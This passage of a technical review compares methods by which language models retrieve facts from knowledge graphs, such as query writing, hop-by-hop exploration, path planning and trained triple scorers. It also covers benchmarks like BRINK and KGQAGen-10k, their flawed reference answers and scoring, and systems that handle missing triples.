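Suppose the graph of dairy companies already exists and a user types "Who controls Fjord Cheese?" Software has to find the few triples that bear on the question, or compute the answer from them. The language model can write a formal query for a database to run. It can also explore the graph one hop at a time, or plan a chain of relations for software to look up. A small trained model can instead pick out likely triples for the language model to read.

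Whichever method a developer chooses, software first has to find the entity that the question mentions, a step called entity linking. If the graph also contains a Fjord Cheese Museum and the software picks that, the search starts from the wrong place. Published scores often don't account for such errors. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), like earlier work, assumes that the entities in each question are already linked correctly.

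The question is also ambiguous. Lind Dairy controls Fjord Cheese directly, but under the control rule Harbour Foods and Nordhavn Group control it too. A user who wants to know who ultimately controls Fjord Cheese needs the company at the end of the chain, and nothing in the question shows how many hops away that is.

### Writing a formal query

In this method the language model receives the question and a description of the graph, usually its ontology. It returns a query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying triples, and a database runs the query. The simplest arrangement takes one model call. With identifiers simplified, the query for the example might be:

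```
SELECT ?owner WHERE { ?owner controls FjordCheese }
```

The database finds every triple that fits the pattern and returns Lind Dairy. If the model writes `controls+` instead, the database follows the relation as many times as it can and returns Lind Dairy, Harbour Foods and Nordhavn Group. The one extra character handles a chain of any length, but the model has to infer that the user wants the whole chain. Both queries run without error, so the user gets no warning if the model picks the wrong one.

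Luo and colleagues note that models also often write queries that don't run. Even a correct query fails if the graph lacks the relation it names. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that required knowing Australia's majority party. The graph had no "majority party" relation for Australia, so the query found nothing, although the graph did name the prime minister, whose party would have led to the answer.

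A more basic difficulty is that real queries need the graph's own identifiers. In Wikidata the Moon is Q405, and a model that can't look this up has to remember it. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by giving models questions about Wikidata with three kinds of prompt. One listed the identifiers that the correct query needed, with their names. Another listed the identifiers without names, and the last gave only the question. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the returned and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

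| Model | Identifiers and names | Identifiers only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.9 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3 | 47.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.7 |

Removing the names lowered accuracy modestly, but removing the identifiers as well made it collapse. Unreadable codes don't fully explain the collapse, because GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 59.3 to 29.1 on DBpedia, whose identifiers are readable words. Even if a model interprets a user's "controls" correctly, it still has to guess whether the relation is named "owner", "parent company" or something else in the graph.

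The first column overstates how well the method works in practice, because the prompt contained exactly the right identifiers, which a working system would have to find. The last column depends on which identifiers the model has memorized, and it is more likely to have memorized those of famous entities. When Ranaldi and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of names and Wikidata identifiers, it matched 24, all of them in the more popular half. Newer models have probably memorized more, but no model can have memorized the identifiers in a company's private graph.

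Newer systems let the model look things up. *LLMs+Graphs* (Khan, Sun and Huang, 2026) describes agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. They fetch the relevant part of the schema, test intermediate queries and repair errors. One such system, SPINACH, revises its queries after an error or an empty result. Another, SPARQL-LLM, checks each query against the schema before running it. Every lookup or repair adds a model call, so the number of calls depends on how many turns the developer allows.

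Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested agents built on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, mainly on UniProt, a public database of proteins. The agents answered simple lookups almost perfectly in trial runs, so the researchers made the other questions harder. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing caught 79 percent of the faults that the researchers had planted in correct queries, but only 2.5 percent of the agents' own wrong answers, because nearly all of those came from queries that returned plausible results. Two annotators sorted a sample of 64 wrong answers that no automatic check had caught and agreed on the cause of 41. In 21 of these the agent had followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had used the wrong filter or scope. Leaving out the plus sign in the Fjord Cheese query would be an error of scope.

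### Queries over company databases

Many companies keep their facts in tables, which software can present as a graph. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether this helps a model answer questions. They used 13 tables from a standard data model for insurers and 43 questions, such as the average time to settle a claim for each policy. In one setup, GPT-4 read the table definitions and wrote a query in SQL, the usual language for querying tables. In the other, it read an ontology of the insurance business and wrote a query in SPARQL, which a platform translated into SQL and ran on the same tables. An answer counted as correct if the query's result matched that of an expert's query.

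| Questions | SQL, % correct | Graph, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reports, up to four tables | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| Calculations, up to four tables | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| Simple reports, more than four tables | 0 | 35.7 |
| Calculations, more than four tables | 0 | 38.7 |
| All | 16.7 | 54.2 |

This study compares a graph with tables. No model in it retrieved a passage, so the result is not evidence that a graph is better than a document collection. The graph was only another view of the tables and held no extra facts. GPT-4 did gain an explanation of the data, because people had written an ontology in business terms and a mapping that connected it to the tables. These captured much of what the columns meant and how the tables fitted together. The SQL prompt contained nothing comparable, and a good description of the tables might have closed part of the gap. All three researchers worked at data.world,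 the company whose platform ran the test.

A follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), also used the ontology to check the queries. If the ontology doesn't allow a person to be a controller, for example, software rejects a query for a person who controls Fjord Cheese and sends it back to the model to repair. On the insurance questions, checking and repair cut the error rate to 19.4 percent. Accuracy improved most on simple questions that needed many tables, and least on calculations over few tables.

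Orzechowski and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied checks of this kind to UniProt's published ontology. The checks flagged 18.9 percent of wrong answers, but also 16.8 percent of correct ones, so a flag was hardly more informative than a random one. One reason was that published ontologies often don't match their data. UniProt's ontology defines the values of one property as decimal numbers, though all 139 are integers. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94 percent used an identifier that differed from the ontology's, mostly because someone had renamed a term. In the insurance study, people had written a mapping that tied the ontology to the tables, so such a mismatch was less likely.

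An ontology that software derived from UniProt's data raised fewer false alarms, flagging 3.5 percent of correct answers, but it caught only 8.2 percent of wrong ones. It was more useful as a description in the prompt, where agents were about 2 points more accurate with it than with the curated ontology. For a developer with an old ontology, summarising what the graph actually contains may therefore be a better first step than building a checker.

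### Exploring the graph hop by hop

In Think-on-Graph, the system that Sun and colleagues introduced, the model doesn't write queries. It explores the graph by beam search, which keeps only the $N$ most promising paths at each depth and drops the rest. For the Fjord Cheese question the search works like this:

1. The model picks out the entity in the question, Fjord Cheese.
2. Software lists every relation attached to that entity, such as "controls" or "based in", and the model keeps up to $N$ of them.
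3. Software fetches the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps up to $N$ paths. One of them leads to Lind Dairy.
4. The model judges whether the paths are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers. If not, steps 2 and 3 start again from the entities it has reached.

The final output is an answer with the paths behind it. Each round takes at most $N$ calls to choose relations, $N$ to choose entities and one to judge the evidence. With a maximum depth of $D$ rounds and one call for the answer, the total is at most

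$$2ND + D + 1$$

Sun and colleagues set both the width and the depth to 3, which allows up to 22 calls. The formula leaves out the call in step 1. Another version lets the model choose only the relations and picks entities at random, which cuts the maximum to $ND + D + 1$, or 13. A beam of width 1 that follows "controls" every time reaches Nordhavn Group in three rounds and ten calls, but the model may decide after the first round that Lind Dairy is a good enough answer. If Nordhavn Group has an owner, a search of depth 3 won't reach it.

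When the search runs out of rounds, the model answers from memory alone. It can also fill gaps from memory during the search. In the Australian example, it found the prime minister in the graph and supplied the party from memory. Exploration therefore handles missing facts better than a formal query does, but part of the answer then has no supporting evidence from the graph.

Think-on-Graph requires no training. Sun and colleagues tested it on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of mostly multi-hop questions over Freebase, and on the simpler WebQSP. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 67.6 percent of the CWQ questions and 82.6 percent of the WebQSP questions. ChatGPT's accuracy on CWQ rose from 38.8 percent without the graph to between 57 and 59 percent with it.

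The method's weakness is that an early mistake ruins every later step. *Faico* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen?" The right path goes from the Dutch city of Nijmegen to Weeze Airport, then to Germany, then across the border relation to France. A model that drops the border relation at some step never retrieves the answer.

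Keeping every neighbour is impractical because their number grows too quickly with each step. When Cheng and colleagues searched Freebase to a depth of five without pruning, the search returned more than 128,000 triples each for 48 percent of the CWQ questions. How large the problem is depends on the direction of the search. Searching upward from Fjord Cheese is easy because a company seldom has more than one controller. But if Nordhavn Group had 2,000 subsidiaries, a model asked "Which cheese makers does Nordhavn Group control?" would have to choose three of the 2,000 names, and the names might not reveal what the companies make.

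Later systems change the order of the steps or which component does them. According to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), Think-on-Graph 2.0 uses a separate program for entity linking and also retrieves text about the entities it has found. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) offers several ways to prune candidate paths, some of which rely on the language model much less than others. A version that prunes in three steps answered 79.8 percent of the CWQ questions and 91.9 percent of the WebQSP questions.

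### Planning a path first

Reasoning on Graphs, a system by Luo and colleagues, separates planning from retrieval. The model first writes a plan in the form of a relation path, a sequence of relations without any entities in it. For the example, the plan might be "controlled by, then controlled by". Software then starts at Fjord Cheese, retrieves every path in the graph that fits the plan, and gives the paths to the model, which writes the answer. This takes two model calls, one to plan and one to answer, however many neighbours the entities have.

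Because a plan contains no company names, it stays valid when the facts change. If Harbour Foods sells Lind Dairy and an editor updates the triple, the same plan leads to the new owner. But a plan has a fixed length. A two-step plan stops at Harbour Foods, so the model has to guess how long the chain is or write several plans.

The model also has to know the names of the graph's relations, and Luo and colleagues say that an ordinary model has "zero knowledge" of them. They therefore fine-tune a model, which means training it further, using questions with known answers. For each question, they find the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in the question and the answer, and train the model to produce them. However, a shortest path may have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the graph places both Fjord Cheese and Harbour Foods in Bergen. Then "based in the same city" connects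 them in two hops, just as the control relations do, and the training would treat both paths as equally good plans for finding an owner.

Fine-tuned planners have trouble outside their training data. In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2025) found that the paths retrieved by Reasoning on Graphs contained 84 percent of the answer entities in the CWQ test when it was trained on CWQ, but only 41 percent when it was trained on WebQSP. They also found that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and vice versa. The original system was trained on both sets, and retraining it on each separately lowered its WebQSP score from 86.7 to 82.2 percent.

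In Faico, a 2026 successor by Cheng and colleagues, a fine-tuned model turns the question into a set of relation types instead of an ordered path. It can output only names that exist in the graph, which prevents invented relations. (*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies a similar restriction to whole triples.) An algorithm then collects every path from the question's entity that uses only those relation types, each at most $k$ times, and passes these paths to a language model.

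The limit $k$ keeps the number of triples manageable, and most questions in the benchmarks need each relation only once or twice. The default is $k = 1$, which suits the question about Nijmegen. On the Fjord Cheese question, it retrieves Lind Dairy and stops, because reaching Harbour Foods requires using "controls" twice. Raising $k$ to 3 would bring in Nordhavn Group but would make the search larger.

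Cheng and colleagues also tested Faico on GrailQA, where 56 percent of the test questions involve a relation type absent from the training data. Faico answered 68.4 percent correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for Paths-over-Graph. On WebQSP, where about 5 percent of the questions have unfamiliar relations, Faico scored 84.0 percent and Paths-over-Graph 73.6 percent. A trained planner therefore looks like a better choice when users ask similar questions about a stable schema than when the schema keeps growing.

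### Selecting triples with a trained scorer

Using a language model to reject thousands of irrelevant triples takes a lot of compute, so SubgraphRAG (Li et al.) uses a small neural network instead. Given the question, the network scores every triple near the question's entity. The language model then uses the 100 highest-scoring triples to produce an answer and an explanation in a single call.

The network scores each triple from embeddings of the question, subject, relation and object, along with numbers that encode how far the triple lies from the question's entity. The distances help the network keep triples that don't mention Fjord Cheese, such as (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy), which a search by similarity alone could miss.

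To compute the distances, software gives the question's entity the value 1 and every other entity 0. In each round, every entity $e$ takes the average of the values of the entities it points to:

$$s_e^{(l+1)} = \text{mean}\{\, s_{e'}^{(l)} : (e, \cdot, e') \in G \,\}$$

In the five control triples from the earlier example, Harbour Foods controls Lind Dairy, Olsen Creamery and Skagen Butter. Fjord Cheese starts with the value 1. After one round, Lind Dairy has the value 1, because it points only to Fjord Cheese. After two rounds, Harbour Foods has 1/3, because one of its three subsidiaries had the value 1. After three rounds, Nordhavn Group has 1/3. Software also passes values in the opposite direction along the arrows and gives the network the values from all rounds, so that the network can learn which combinations of distance and relation tend to matter.

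On CWQ, the selected triples contained 91 percent of the answer entities, compared with 58 percent for a search by similarity alone. Retrieval for the whole test took 12 seconds of computing, against 2,327 seconds for Reasoning on Graphs, though these times exclude queries to the graph. How many triples to send also depends on the language model that reads them. GPT-4o-mini improved when it received more triples, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got worse.

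Some systems instead use a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the numbers representing each entity by combining them with those of its neighbours. GNN-RAG (2024), for example, uses one to predict likely answers and then retrieves the shortest paths to them. Li and colleagues tried adding a graph neural network to their own scorer and often got worse results. They suspect that mixing in the neighbours' meanings adds noise. However, GNN-RAG retrieved more of the answers to CWQ questions of three or more hops, 79 percent against SubgraphRAG's 74 percent.

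SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately, so the selected triples may not form a chain. If (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy) ranked 101st, the language model would receive both ends of the ownership chain without the middle. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on CWQ, SubgraphRAG retrieved on average 75 percent of the relation types a question needed, but all of them for only 48 percent of the questions.

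Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025), in *DAGR*, studied this tension between finding the right content and keeping the structure connected. Their system splits a question into sub-questions, such as "Who controls Fjord Cheese?" and "Who controls that company?", and retrieves a small subgraph for each. It scores entities and relations by a weighted average of their similarity to the sub-question and to the whole question, and then merges the subgraphs. More weight on the sub-questions meant that the merged graph contained the answer more often. With more weight on the whole question, the graph was denser and better connected. Accuracy was highest in between, at weights from 0.4 to 0.8. (The printed formula attaches this weight to the sub-question, but the prose and the experiments attach it to the whole question.)

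The gain over retrieving once for the whole question was modest. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 58.1 percent on CWQ and from 76.5 to 77.4 percent on WebQSP, whose questions are simpler. The system needs one call to split the question, one for each sub-question and one for the answer, which averages 4.8 calls per question on CWQ. Since each sub-question builds on the previous answer, a wrong first answer makes the next search start from the wrong company.

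### Calls, time and accuracy on the same questions

Cheng and colleagues ran several of these systems on CWQ. The call counts in the table exclude calls to the fine-tuned model that proposes relations, so Reasoning on Graphs and Faico each make one more call than shown.

| System | Model calls | Input tokens | Seconds per question | Top answer correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 11.4 | 7,651 | 104.4 | 36.2 |
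| Paths-over-Graph | 9.3 | 25,185 | 180.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 1 | 948 | 5.2 | 43.8 |
| SubgraphRAG | 1 | 4,445 | 7.8 | 48.2 |
| Faico | 1 | 3,295 | 10.3 | 70.5 |

Systems that call the language model at many steps took minutes, while the others took seconds. Extra calls did not reliably improve accuracy, since Think-on-Graph made the most calls and scored lowest. Cheng and colleagues built Faico, so their ranking of it deserves some caution, but the differences in time are too large for any bias to matter much.

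The accuracy figures are harder to compare across papers. Think-on-Graph scores 36 percent here and 68 percent in its own paper, which used a different language model and a more lenient measure. Li and colleagues could not reproduce its published results with the published code. They also found that several papers that claim to report whether the first answer is correct instead count a correct answer anywhere in the response. The reported number of calls per question for Think-on-Graph also varies. Li and colleagues give 6 to 8, Cheng and colleagues give 11.4, and Six and colleagues give 22.6 on CWQ, which is above the published maximum of 22.

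Part of each score also comes from questions the model can answer without retrieval. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one correct answer to 52 percent of the WebQSP questions and 32 percent of the CWQ questions without any triples, and to 87 and 57 percent with SubgraphRAG's triples. Freebase consists of public facts that a model may have seen many times in training, an advantage it would not have with a private graph of dairy companies.

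## Whether models infer missing facts or look up stated ones

Most of the scores in the previous section come from WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA, where a high score doesn't show that a system can infer missing facts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, point out that the people who built these question sets kept only questions that a formal query could answer from the graph. The graph therefore states every fact needed to reach each answer. A multi-hop question still requires combining several triples, but none of them is missing. If the dairy graph listed (Harbour Foods, controls, Fjord Cheese) as a triple, a system could name Harbour Foods without applying the control rule.

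A fair test of whether a model infers missing facts deletes a triple but keeps the premises from which it follows. Several experimenters have deleted triples at random or along the shortest path from the entity in the question to the answer, but such deletions can make a question unanswerable. Without (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese), nothing else in the example reveals who controls Fjord Cheese. A system may then fail even if it reasons well, and it can succeed only by remembering the fact or guessing it.

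### BRINK: delete the conclusion, keep the premises

Zhou and colleagues built such a test, called BRINK (Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge), in four steps:

1. They ran the rule-mining program AMIE 3 on a complete graph and kept rules with a standard confidence of at least 0.3, a PCA confidence of at least 0.4 and a head coverage of at least 0.1.
2. For each rule, they took up to 30 cases in which the graph contained both the premises and the conclusion. They deleted the conclusion and made sure that no deletion removed a premise that another case needed.
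3. GPT-4 turned each deleted triple into a question, with one of the triple's two entities as the answer.
4. They listed every correct answer found in the complete graph, since a person may have several brothers, and thinned out questions whose answers came up too often.

They did this for an artificial graph of family relations, a sample of Freebase and a large extract from Wikidata.

| Graph | Triples | Deleted | Rules | Questions |
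|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 17,615 | 1,830 | 145 | 2,165 |
| FB15k-237 (Freebase) | 204,087 | 5,904 | 1,066 | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 235 | 34,651 |

The counts don't quite fit the description. A limit of 30 cases for each of 235 rules would allow at most 7,050 questions about Wikidata5m, so the limit presumably didn't apply there.

For a question about the Lumia 610, a Nokia phone, Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple that places it in the Nokia Rise series. They kept the triples stating that the Lumia 620 followed the 610 and that the 620 belongs to Nokia Rise. The deleted triple follows from these two by a mined rule. Another question, from the Family graph, asks for the brother of person 139. The remaining triples state that 139 is the father of person 14 and that person 205 is an uncle of 14. The expected answer is 205.

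Neither conclusion strictly follows, because a phone can belong to a different series from its successor and an uncle can be the mother's brother. The graph may have confirmed only three in ten predictions of a rule with a confidence of 0.3. So BRINK measures whether a system reaches a plausible conclusion from the remaining facts, and penalises a system that declines to guess. Testing deduction would require rules that hold by definition, like the control rule.

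Zhou and colleagues checked that the questions were answerable by giving two models the premises and the mined rule. GPT-3.5 found the deleted answer in 84 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the graph, and GPT-4o in 90 to 94 percent. Even these old models could usually apply a rule they were given. The systems under test had a harder task because they had to find the premises in the graph and answer without being given the rule.

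In the main experiments, random numbers replaced entity names so that a model couldn't answer from memory. For example, "Barack Obama" became 39.

### How BRINK scores an answer

Many questions have several correct answers, only one of which depends on the deleted triple. Zhou and colleagues call it the hard answer. Let $P_q$ be the set of answers that a system gives to question $q$, $A_q$ the set of correct answers, and $a_q$ the hard answer. Over a set of questions $Q$,

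$$\text{Hits@Any} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}[P_q \cap A_q \neq \emptyset] \qquad \text{Hits@Hard} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}[a_q \in P_q]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The Hard Hits Rate is the share of successful questions in which the system also found the hard answer:

$$\text{HHR} = \frac{\text{Hits@Hard}}{\text{Hits@Any}}$$

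Suppose the question is which companies Harbour Foods controls, and the triple about Lind Dairy has been deleted. A system that looks up the two remaining triples and answers "Olsen Creamery and Skagen Butter" scores on Hits@Any but not on Hits@Hard.

Generate-on-Graph fills gaps in a graph with triples the language model produces from memory. After the deletions, its Hits@Any on the Family graph hardly changed, going from 0.60 to 0.58, but its Hard Hits Rate fell from 0.96 to 0.28 because it mostly named other correct relatives instead of the one missing from the graph. Hits@Hard, the product of the two, fell from about 0.58 to 0.16 on Family and from about 0.26 to 0.05 on FB15k-237. Hits@Any alone would have suggested that the system coped well with the incomplete Family graph.

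### What the six systems did

Zhou and colleagues tested six other systems in their main experiments. They trained Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever on BRINK's own questions. G-Retriever selects a connected piece of the graph by its similarity to the question. The other three systems, Think-on-Graph, StructGPT and Plan-on-Graph, used GPT-3.5 without further training. StructGPT has the model fetch triples through a fixed set of functions, while Plan-on-Graph has it split the question into parts and can correct its course.

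The Hard Hits Rate fell sharply for all six systems on all three graphs. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, reproduce the F1 scores for Wikidata5m from the runs in which the entities kept their readable names:

| System | Trained on the questions | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG | yes | 0.78–0.79 | 0.62–0.68 |
| G-Retriever | yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
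| StructGPT | no | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | no | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | no | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Deleting less than 0.2 percent of the triples in Wikidata5m halved the scores of the untrained systems. G-Retriever's score barely changed because it was already low. It searches by text similarity, which tends to retrieve the right entity along with many irrelevant ones, whether or not a triple connects the right one to the question.

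Training clearly helped, but it's less clear what the trained systems learned. Zhou and colleagues split the questions at random, so questions based on the same rule can appear in both the training set and the test set. A planner that has seen many questions about phone series can learn to go through the successor model without gaining a general ability to infer. Reasoning on Graphs also did worse than the untrained Plan-on-Graph on symmetric relations such as sibling, where the missing triple is an existing one reversed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the training overfitted to particular patterns.

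Restoring the readable names consistently raised scores on both complete and incomplete graphs. Official Freebase identifiers, such as /m/02mjmr for Barack Obama, were hardly better than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but names also make searching easier. When Think-on-Graph has to choose three neighbours out of hundreds, the model can judge their relevance from names but not from numbers. A private graph lies somewhere between the two conditions, since its names are readable but the model has memorised nothing about them.

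In one worked example, a question asks for the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The graph contains the facts that New York City includes Manhattan and that the Manhattan figure comes from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The system retrieved neither fact. It followed a path from New York City through a phone number to Pace University, and gave the university as its answer.

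The other question asks who Ian Holm's spouse is. The system retrieved the triple (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton), along with many paths through actors nominated for the same awards, and some of those paths ended in a type of union. It answered "Marriage". Zhou and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure, but in their printed example, the retrieved triple contains the answer. The model failed to pick out one relevant line among many irrelevant ones.

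Across systems and graphs, about seven in ten failures occurred because no path supporting the answer reached the model. In the rest, the model received a supporting path but still answered incorrectly.

A rule engine would restore every deleted triple by forward chaining with the mined rules, since each triple follows from one of those rules and premises that remain in the graph. It would also add many false triples, because many of the rules are only moderately reliable. None of the six systems runs such an engine.

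### Wrong answers in the question sets

BRINK addresses one weakness of the usual question sets. Another is that many of their reference answers are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 sets by hand. They judged 52 percent of the sampled answers correct in WebQSP, 49.3 percent in CWQ, 30 percent in GrailQA and 20 percent in MetaQA. The average over all 16 sets was 57 percent. For most sets the sample was only 60 pairs, so a figure like GrailQA's could be off by a dozen points either way, but the set would still be unreliable.

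Some reference answers are of the wrong type. WebQSP, for example, gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are incomplete, as when Dynamic-KGQA accepts only Lindsay Lohan for a question about American actresses. Some questions are ambiguous or have no factual answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with kids. FreeBaseQA had almost no wrong answers, but GPT-4o got 90 percent of the questions right without a graph, so the dataset hardly tests retrieval.

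Outdated answers are a special case because they favour graph systems. WebQSP's answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A system that reads Freebase, which stopped changing around then, will find Humala and be marked correct, while a model that answers from more recent knowledge will be marked wrong. So part of the advantage that graph systems show over models without a graph comes from reading the same old source as the people who wrote the answers.

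Zhang and colleagues also built a cleaner set, KGQAGen-10k, from Wikidata. They start from an entity on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collect some of its neighbours. GPT-4.1 judges whether the collected triples can support a question of at least two hops, and requests more if they can't. It then writes the question, the answer, the supporting triples and a SPARQL query. The question-answer pair enters the set only if the query, run on Wikidata, returns the same answer. A weaker model may repair a faulty query up to three times. Of 15,451 pairs, 10,787 passed, and 289 of the 300 that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand were correct.

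| Input | Llama 2 7B, % correct | GPT-4o, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.3 | 54.2 |
| Question and a graph retrieval system | 27.3 | 59.0–60.2 |
| Question and the supporting triples | 73.8 | 84.9 |

In the Llama column, the retrieval system is Reasoning on Graphs, and in the GPT-4o column, the range covers three systems, including Think-on-Graph. Those three improved on GPT-4o's memory by only about 5 or 6 points, while giving it the right triples improved on its memory by more than 30. As with BRINK, finding the evidence was the main difficulty. KGQAGen-10k still can't test inference, because a question enters the set only if a query finds its answer in Wikidata. Its answers are better than those in the older sets, but its questions are selected the same way.

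### Faulty scoring

Researchers in this field usually report Hits@1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues read the published code and found that the programs for Reasoning on Graphs, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever don't rank answers at all. The first two accept any text that contains the right name, a lenient way of counting that Li and colleagues had also noticed. Under that rule, "not Barack Obama" counts as correct when the answer is Barack Obama, and a system can raise its score by listing many candidates. "Accuracy" also varies in meaning, since some programs require an exact match and others accept any text that contains the answer.

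Zhang and colleagues found the opposite fault in question sets that demand an exact match. WebQSP gives "AUD" as the answer to what the Australian dollar is called, so exact matching marks "Australian dollar" wrong. When they had GPT-4o-mini decide whether a rejected answer meant the same as the reference, GPT-4o's accuracy on KGQAGen-10k without a graph rose from 45.3 to 54.2 percent. Scoring alone could therefore make two papers' results for the same model on the same questions differ by about nine points.

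Scores on BRINK dropped even with lenient scoring, so the choice of measure doesn't account for the drops. Reasoning on Graphs fell from 69.5 to 63.0 percent when the graph was incomplete, and Plan-on-Graph fell from 57.6 to 45.3 percent.

These faults weaken several results from earlier in the report. The published scores of Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG are too high to compare with scores from systems that had to give an exact answer. Böckling and colleagues tested on MetaQA, where four in five of the sampled reference answers were wrong, so their 68 percent measures agreement with a film database more than correctness. Small gains are also doubtful, such as the 0.9 points that the sub-question method of Six and colleagues gained on WebQSP and the 1.4 points by which Faico beat Paths-over-Graph on CWQ. With about half of the reference answers wrong, differences of this size could easily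 come from which wrong answers a system reproduces. The large differences in time and number of model calls still hold because they don't depend on the reference answers.

### Which missing facts do the damage

Some missing triples matter more than others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, each with a small graph of supporting triples. They deleted about 30 percent of each graph in four ways but kept the question and correct answer the same. The 13 systems they tested ranged from graph neural networks to language models that simply read the triples.

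| Triples deleted | Loss in F1, in points (lowest to highest of 13 systems) |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| Next to the question's entity, but not touching the answer | −24.1 to 4.2 |
| Of the most frequent relation types | −5.2 to 11.2 |
| Touching the answer, or one hop from it | 10.3 to 21.3 |

A negative loss means the system improved. NSM, an older neural network, gained 24 points when triples around the question's entity were removed, presumably because they had interfered with its answers.

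Deletions near the question's entity have a surprisingly small effect, given that all these questions need at least two hops and deleting a triple next to the starting entity can remove the first link of the chain. In the dairy example, finding who controls the owner of Fjord Cheese requires the triple (Lind Dairy, controls, Fjord Cheese). One possible reason for the small effect is that some of the supporting graphs include extra triples around the starting entity that the answer doesn't need. Another is that in such a small graph a model can often spot the entity that fits the question without following the chain from its beginning. If so, even a correct multi-hop answer is weak evidence that the model chained the facts.

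MissDiag doesn't check whether a deleted fact can still be inferred, so the heavy loss from deleting facts near the answer mainly shows how much the systems depend on stated facts, not that they reason badly without them. The plain language models lost 26.7 points when the supporting graph was small but only 7.4 when it was large, probably because a large graph is more likely to mention the answer elsewhere.

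The language models in this experiment were all small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 of 85.3 by reading the complete triples directly, while six graph systems built on the same model scored between 45.7 and 81.7. When the evidence already fits in the prompt, reading it directly works better than using an elaborate procedure to explore it.

### Guessing the missing fact

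Some newer systems try to fill the gap. Explore-over-Graph, by El Khatib and Difallah, does so with statistics and embeddings. At each entity it considers the relations that the graph records for that entity, and also those that are common for entities of the same type. If $F[t,j]$ is the number of times that relation $j$ occurs with entities of type $t$, the score of a relation is its share of the total:

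$$\psi(r_j \mid e) = \frac{F[t,j]}{\sum_k F[t,k]}$$

An embedding model then ranks the entities that might complete the relation, and the language model picks from the list. If the graph were missing the triple about who controls Lind Dairy, the statistics would still suggest that a dairy has a controller, and the embeddings would yield candidates.

The system usually identifies what kind of fact is missing but has trouble working out the fact itself. When El Khatib and Difallah deleted up to 80 percent of the triples that WebQSP questions depend on, a search restricted to the recorded relations included the right first relation for only 10.5 percent of the questions, down from 80.2 percent on the complete graph. With the statistics, the figure stayed between 77 and 78 percent. But the average rank of the correct entity in the embedding model's list slipped from 2 on the complete graph to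 15 with 40 percent of the triples deleted and 51 with 80 percent deleted. In 84 to 94 percent of the system's wrong answers, the correct entity never reached the language model.

On the Wikidata part of BRINK, Explore-over-Graph with GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on the complete graph and 0.52 on the incomplete one. The second score is well above the 0.32 to 0.40 of the other untrained systems on the incomplete graph, but below the scores of Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG.

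*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes GraSP, a system that uses a graph neural network to condense an entity's neighbourhood into vectors and feeds them to a small language model in place of text. The small model picks out the relevant entities, and GPT-5.2 answers the question. In one example, the graph has no triple that places Nelson Mandela on Robben Island, but it lists three fellow prisoners who were there, and the system infers the island from them.

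GraSP beat six rival systems, all but one of which ran on GPT-5.2, on three incomplete question sets. On CWQ with 40 percent of the key triples deleted, it scored 68.6 percent, against 59.2 for Think-on-Graph. But it's doubtful that the vectors help by making up for missing triples, because they should then matter much more when triples are missing. Removing them lowered the score on CWQ by 4.7 points on the incomplete version and 3.9 on the complete one, and on WebQSP by 4.3 and 4.2. The Mandela example doesn't prove much either, since GPT-5.2 could surely name the island without a graph.

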